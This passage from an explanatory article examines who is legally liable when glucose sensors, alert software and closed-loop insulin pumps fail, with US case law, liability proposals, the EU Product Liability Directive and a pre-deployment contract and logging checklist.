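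Other courts have disagreed about whether such controls block lawsuits. In 2021, a Georgia court refused to dismiss claims over the same sensor on this ground because FDA had not yet codified the controls. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found the controls for a vein filter too general to block a lawsuit, as Midpage's *Booker v. Bard* describes. The two Dexcom rulings don't bind other courts, so a patient's right to sue may depend on where the case is heard and how precisely FDA wrote its rules.

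### An alert that never came

Suppose a woman with type 1 diabetes lives alone. At 3:00 a.m. her blood glucose is 45 mg/dL, but her sensor reads 85, so the glucose query finds nothing. She has a seizure and suffers lasting brain damage.

In the advisory version of this case, the system can only sound an alarm on the patient's phone and alert her clinic. She may have a claim against each of four parties.

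| Defendant | What she has to prove | Main defense |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | A competent clinician would have chosen another sensor, set other limits or warned her when to test her blood | No alert arrived, and it was reasonable to trust an authorized sensor |
| Hospital | It ran the monitoring service carelessly, for example by ignoring a sensor recall | It followed sound procedures and had no sign of a fault |
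| Sensor manufacturer | A defect in the sensor or its warnings caused the injury | Preemption, an adequate warning or misuse |
| Software supplier | A flaw in the query or display hid a low that better software would have found | The software correctly processed a wrong reading |

She also has to show that an alert would have helped. US civil courts generally require her to prove that this is more likely than not. If she slept through six of her last ten night alarms, an alert might have had only a 40 percent chance of waking her, which could defeat her claim even if she proves the sensor was defective.

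*Dickson v. Dexcom* is the closest real case. Katelyn Dickson said that her Dexcom G6 glucose sensor failed to warn her of low glucose before she crashed her car at 65 miles an hour. Emergency responders measured her glucose at 53 mg/dL. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana first held that federal law preempted most of her claims, but it let her revise her failure-to-warn claim. She then cited analyses of injury reports to FDA, but these did not show how many people used the sensor or that its risks were greater than FDA had considered. In *Dickson v. Dexcom Inc* (2024), the same court permanently dismissed her remaining claim, and no court decided whether the sensor had failed.

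If the sensor correctly detects the low but nobody at the clinic reads the alert, the clinic and the software supplier bear more responsibility. The Fourth Circuit's *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022) concerned a similar failure in a hospital. A surgeon wanted continuous oxygen monitoring for a 25-year-old man after gallbladder surgery. When she chose "once" and "daily" from the menus in Cerner's ordering software, the software moved the start to 10:00 the next morning. The order screen still showed that afternoon's time. The new start time appeared on a later list, but she approved all 30 of her orders without seeing it. Nobody monitored the man's oxygen overnight, and he suffered brain damage.

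The hospital and the surgeon's employer settled. The trial court ruled for Cerner, but the appeals court sent the case back for trial because a jury could reasonably find that the software's design and lack of warnings helped cause the injury. An injury can have more than one cause under Virginia law, so the family didn't have to rule out mistakes by the hospital or the surgeon. The ruling isn't binding precedent, but it is a good counterargument if a supplier claims the clinician should have checked.

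A developer's contract can help it escape a claim, however. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, which Mello and Guha describe, heart-screening software wrongly classified a young adult as "normal", and he died weeks later. The court let the case against the physicians go to trial because they allegedly should have questioned the result. But it dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the license gave physicians the final decision.

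### A call that should have gone out

Now suppose that her phone should have called an ambulance after a sixty-second countdown. The sensor still reads 85, so no call goes out.

She no longer has to prove that an alarm would have woken her, only that an ambulance would probably have arrived in time to prevent the damage. She still has to prove a defect. A company can point out that it never promised to detect every emergency, and a disclosed miss rate, like the one for Google's pulse detection, isn't automatically a design defect. A promise that the feature always works would weaken that defense, as Zoll's alleged promises did.

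The clinician may have little to do with a feature that the patient bought and turned on herself. To win a claim against the clinician, she would need to show that the clinician carelessly recommended the feature over something safer. The clinician could reply that they did not choose the feature or know she was relying on it. A hospital would have more responsibility if it supplied the phone or set the countdown, but it could defend itself by showing that it had tested the setup and explained its limits.

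The software supplier's position depends on why the call failed. If the query received a false reading, the supplier can blame the sensor. If the query worked but the phone dropped the call, the woman can point to a specific fault in the supplier's product. If she canceled the countdown while confused, the supplier would probably argue that she stopped the call. But confusion is a well-known symptom of low glucose, and her lawyers could argue that a safer design would have checked her glucose again and restarted the countdown.

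No US court appears to have ruled on a watch or phone that failed to call for help. *Godelia* is the nearest comparison because the defibrillator vest in that case was also supposed to act without the wearer's approval. But the vest is a prescribed, high-risk device, and a court might expect less of a consumer watch.

### A pump that acted on a false reading

In the closed-loop version, the sensor also controls an insulin pump. Earlier in the night, the same error made a glucose of 140 look like 180, and the pump gave extra insulin. The system therefore helped cause the low glucose that it later failed to detect.

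To win against her clinician, she would have to show that the clinician entered unsafe settings, chose an unsuitable patient or failed to act on a known problem. The clinician can reply that the software chose each dose. The hospital might be liable for poor training or maintenance, but not simply because its patient used the pump. A person's mistake is easier to describe in court than an algorithm's. In *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic*, another case described by Mello and Guha, someone made an error while reprogramming an infusion pump, which led to a fatal morphine dose. The patient's side sued the physicians, a technician and the clinic.

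She could argue that the pump manufacturer should have designed the pump to detect an implausible reading or limit the total dose. The manufacturer would probably blame the sensor and might claim preemption. If another company supplied the dosing software, she would need to show that the software's forecast or limits were defective, and that company could argue that the software worked as specified.

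*Higginbottom v. Dexcom, Inc.* (2024), a similar federal case in California, concerns the death of Anthony Higginbottom, a minor who used a Dexcom sensor and a Tandem pump. According to his father's complaint, he put in a new sensor one evening in August 2020, and it gave falsely high readings. At 7:28 the next morning it read 218, and he gave himself a correction dose. The pump kept adding insulin and gave another large dose at 8:43 while he was driving. He lost consciousness, crashed and died.

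The court held that federal law preempted the claims against Dexcom. It did not find the claims against Tandem preempted, because it had to accept at that stage that the pump was a Class II device, and Tandem hadn't argued that specific FDA requirements applied to such a pump. But it dismissed the claims against Tandem too, because the complaint mostly described a bad sensor and didn't identify a flaw in the pump's design. The father could file an amended complaint.

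California law created two further difficulties. It doesn't allow strict liability claims over the design of prescription devices, and it generally requires a manufacturer to warn the physician, not the patient. The second rule is poorly suited to a closed-loop system, because the wearer has to respond to the pump at night.

The case shows how hard it can be to sue over a system made by two companies. One company may be legally protected from the claim, while the other can say that its product only acted on the data it received from the first. A patient may need both companies' logs to find the defect, but might lose the case before getting them.

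A falsely low reading can make the pump stop insulin, and the wearer may develop ketoacidosis. The patient has to prove much the same things, but the harm takes hours to develop, so the companies have more room to argue that she ignored symptoms or warnings. Courts are still considering several pump cases. Mealey's *Medtronic Says Insulin Pump Claims Preempted, Seeks Dismissal With Prejudice* (2026) reports that the manufacturer asked a Washington court to dismiss a lawsuit over a death from ketoacidosis. Mealey's *Insulin Pump Maker Moves To Dismiss Wrongful Death Case On Preemption Grounds* (2026) covers a similar request in Colorado.

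### Who should carry the blame?

Bitterman and colleagues, who proposed five levels of autonomy for medical AI, would hold clinicians liable when they use assistive software, because the clinician makes the final judgment. At the middle level, conditional automation, those responsible for the AI would be liable for errors the software caused directly, and the clinician would be liable for errors made after taking over as backup.

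The main objection is that a clinician can make the final decision without much control. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) warn in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that clinicians may take the blame for recommendations they can neither fully understand nor influence. The objection is strong for the woman's missed low, since her clinician received nothing to judge, but weaker for a clinician who had two days to review a draft insulin order and approved it without reading it.

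The middle-level rule is also hard to apply fairly when a clinician takes over late. Suppose the pump alarms at 3:05, a nurse calls at 3:10 and the seizure starts at 3:12. The nurse took over, but probably too late to change anything. A fair rule would take into account what the nurse could still have done, as well as who was in charge when the injury happened.

The AMA (2019) wants liability to fall on whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks and prevent harm. It says developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for failures and carry insurance. It also says that any person or organization that requires clinicians to use a system in a way that prevents them from reducing its risks should be liable. An AMA document from 2026 still includes this policy.

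These principles address the objection about control better than a rule based only on the software's level. But the AMA represents physicians, who benefit from these principles, and it is not clear which software counts as "autonomous". Under the AMA's later billing taxonomy, software that recommends a treatment for a physician to accept or reject is autonomous Level I. Bitterman and colleagues would call much of this software decision support and hold the clinician liable.

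The AMA also supports laws requiring AI tools to operate at the treating physician's direction, according to a resolution reported in Awesome Capital's *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026). This is a reasonable safety policy, but it could undermine the AMA's position on liability, because a developer could argue that a physician who directs the tool should also be liable for what it does.

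*Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, by Abramoff, Tobey and Char, defines a medical AI system as autonomous if it makes clinical decisions without human oversight and its creator assumes medical liability. Their example is software that diagnoses eye damage from diabetes. A general practitioner who uses it can't check the diagnosis, so it makes sense for the creator to be liable for it.

The definition works less well for an insulin pump, whose result depends on one company's sensor, another's algorithm and a clinician's settings. A company could also avoid liability by calling its product assistive. A definition in a paper doesn't oblige a company to pay, so buyers should check that the company accepts liability in the contract and has insurance to cover it.

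State medical boards put more weight on the physician. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) adopted a report on AI in April 2024. Law360 quotes the federation's view that failing to apply human judgment to any AI output violates a physician's professional duties. The report isn't binding, but JD Supra points out that the boards FSMB represents have authority over physicians. One mistake could therefore lead to both discipline by a board and court-ordered compensation.

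A physician can reasonably apply judgment to a proposed diagnosis, but a clinic with 500 patients on self-adjusting insulin pumps would have to judge up to 144,000 dose decisions a day. Read literally, the duty to apply judgment would hold physicians responsible for decisions that nobody could review. It makes sense for a closed-loop system only if it means choosing suitable patients, setting limits and reviewing results.

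The AMA's principle that liability should follow the ability to prevent harm seems the best starting point, provided that courts also apply it to clinicians. Clinicians control the settings and their response to the alerts they receive, the hospital controls staffing, the manufacturer controls the sensor, and whoever wrote the query controls what it misses. None of them should escape liability just because someone else was formally in the loop.

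### Problems with continuous data

No US ruling appears to settle whether a clinic must review wearable data that patients send it. A court would probably look at what the clinic agreed to do and what similar clinics do. A clinic that tells patients "we monitor your glucose" but checks it only on weekdays risks a claim. Telling patients clearly that nobody reads the data at night reduces that risk, but it may not protect a clinic that sends home a patient who obviously needs overnight monitoring.

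A competent clinician isn't expected to read every measurement, so the more realistic question is whether the clinic had a reasonable way to find the dangerous ones. Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* uses a teaching case about a hospital tool that checks patient records every 15 minutes and alerts a nurse when the predicted risk of sepsis reaches 25 percent. If that prediction is accurate, about three in four alerts at the threshold are false. Ignoring an alert therefore isn't necessarily negligent, but the nurse should have a reason, such as a recent examination of the patient.

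Night alerts make the clinic's own negligence more important. If the clinic sends urgent alerts to a doctor who is off duty, the doctor may have a good defense because nobody assigned them to respond, but the clinic's defense is weaker because it chose the recipient. The clinic should expect some messages to go unread, so a system that records an alert as "sent" without checking for a reply gives it little protection.

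A wearer who ignores a warning may share the fault. In many states, a patient who suffers $1 million in damages and is 30 percent at fault receives $700,000, though some states bar the claim if the patient's share of the fault is above a certain level. A wearer who ignores one clear alarm while awake is more at fault than one who sleeps through it or silences the fifth false alarm that night. If the wearer ignored the warning because of the system's earlier false alarms, her lawyers can use them as evidence of poor design.

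Warnings about who should use a device can also affect liability. Dickson was pregnant, and the sensor's user guide said not to use it during pregnancy. Dexcom argued that she had misused the sensor, but the court decided the case on preemption without ruling on that defense.

Companies sometimes try to limit claims through the terms that users accept in an app. Legal Newsline's *Court shoots down arbitration over Dexcom diabetes monitor claims* describes a lawsuit by patients who had clicked on terms that sent disputes to private arbitration. A California appeals court let them sue in court anyway. The court in *Dickson* also refused to enforce such a clause, because the app's screen didn't make clear that the user was giving up claims over the sensor itself. A court might enforce the clause if the screen were clearer.

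A "wellness only" label has similar limits. It can help a company argue that nobody should have used its wristband to make medical decisions, but a court may give more weight to advertisements that show people using it to detect heart attacks. Light regulation helps the company sell the wristband, but it could also make the company easier to sue. An exempt product may have a weaker preemption defense than a regulated device, because FDA may not have set specific requirements for it.

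Proving what happened often depends on logs. LDM Law (2022) describes a trial in which a family sought more than $34 million for a brain injury a patient suffered after a scan. Records from the scanner and the contrast dye injector, along with audit trails, helped show who knew what and when. The jury found for the hospital. Similar records could show whether a glucose alert reached a phone, whether someone opened it and how much insulin the pump gave afterward.

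Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that courts may draw a conclusion against a party that fails to preserve or disclose information under its control. Even a complete log may not be neutral. Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, points out that developers can design the records on which their future liability depends. For example, software could record "clinician reviewed" whenever somebody opens a screen, even for two seconds. The hospital should check what each entry means before it relies on the log.

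### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes several of these claims easier. It explicitly counts software as a product. After a correction in May 2026, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026. Member states have to write it into national law.

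Older products stay under the 1985 directive. Wearers replace a glucose sensor every couple of weeks but keep a pump much longer, so a closed-loop system could fall under both the old and new rules for years.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers its instructions, its foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users and the other products it will probably connect to. It also considers whether a product meant to prevent harm, such as a glucose alarm, failed to do so. The patient doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

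The woman with the missed low would still have to prove a defect, her injury and the link between them, but the directive gives her some help:

- If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the manufacturer has to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The court can limit this to what is necessary and protect trade secrets.
- The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer doesn't comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury.
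- If the product is defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions. They would still have helped a family like the one in *Higginbottom*, who had to explain the pump's design before they could investigate fully. EU law has no equivalent of the US preemption defense for authorized devices. A manufacturer can escape liability if complying with a legal requirement caused the defect, but not just because a notified body assessed the product.

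A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. It can't use that defense if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. For example, if new firmware makes a sensor read 10 mg/dL too high, the company can't avoid liability by proving that the original version was accurate. Another business that substantially modifies a product and puts it back into use can become liable as its manufacturer, so a hospital group should get legal advice before rewriting a supplier's query.

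A clinic's mistake doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient, although the patient's own fault can. The manufacturer can't exclude this liability with a disclaimer. Patients generally have three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the injury, the defect and the responsible company. The usual outer limit is 10 years after the product goes on the market, or 25 if the injury was slow to appear.

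The directive doesn't cover free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which could include some insulin-dosing apps that patients install themselves. It also leaves ordinary malpractice and hospital negligence to national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. A patient may therefore get more help with evidence against a sensor manufacturer than against a clinic that ignored the sensor's alerts.

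### A checklist before the system goes live

Mello and Guha advise hospitals to judge each tool by how likely it is to make errors, how likely somebody is to catch them, how much harm they could do and how likely an injured patient is to win compensation. They also suggest using purchase negotiations to obtain better terms. For a wearable system, the contract should:

- name who answers each alert, during which hours, and who takes over if that person doesn't reply;
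- make the developer pay for errors in the software's output, and the hospital for poor setup or misuse;
- remove any clause that gives a clinician "final responsibility" for actions they can't review in time;
- require the supplier to disclose how it validated the query, report known faults and give notice before an update;
- give the hospital prompt access to the supplier's logs after an injury.

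An indemnity is worth little if the supplier can't pay, so the contract should also set a minimum level of insurance. One faulty update can injure many people, so the supplier's total coverage has to allow for that. The hospital and its clinicians should ask their own insurers in writing whether their policies cover remote monitoring, actions that software starts, and any queries the hospital has written or changed. A manufacturer needs to check that its policy covers software updates and every country where it sells.

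For each event, the records should include:

- the raw signal if the device stores it, the processed readings and any gaps;
- the sensor model, software version, query and settings in use at the time;
- when the system sent each alert, when it reached the recipient and when somebody opened it;
- any cancellation, override or change of treatment, with the person's reason if they gave one;
- the instructions and warnings that the patient received, and what they agreed to.

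All the clocks should agree, because a three-minute difference could make a nurse's reply appear to come before the alert. After a serious injury, staff should keep the sensor and pump, stop automatic data deletion, and copy the logs before anybody resets or updates the device.
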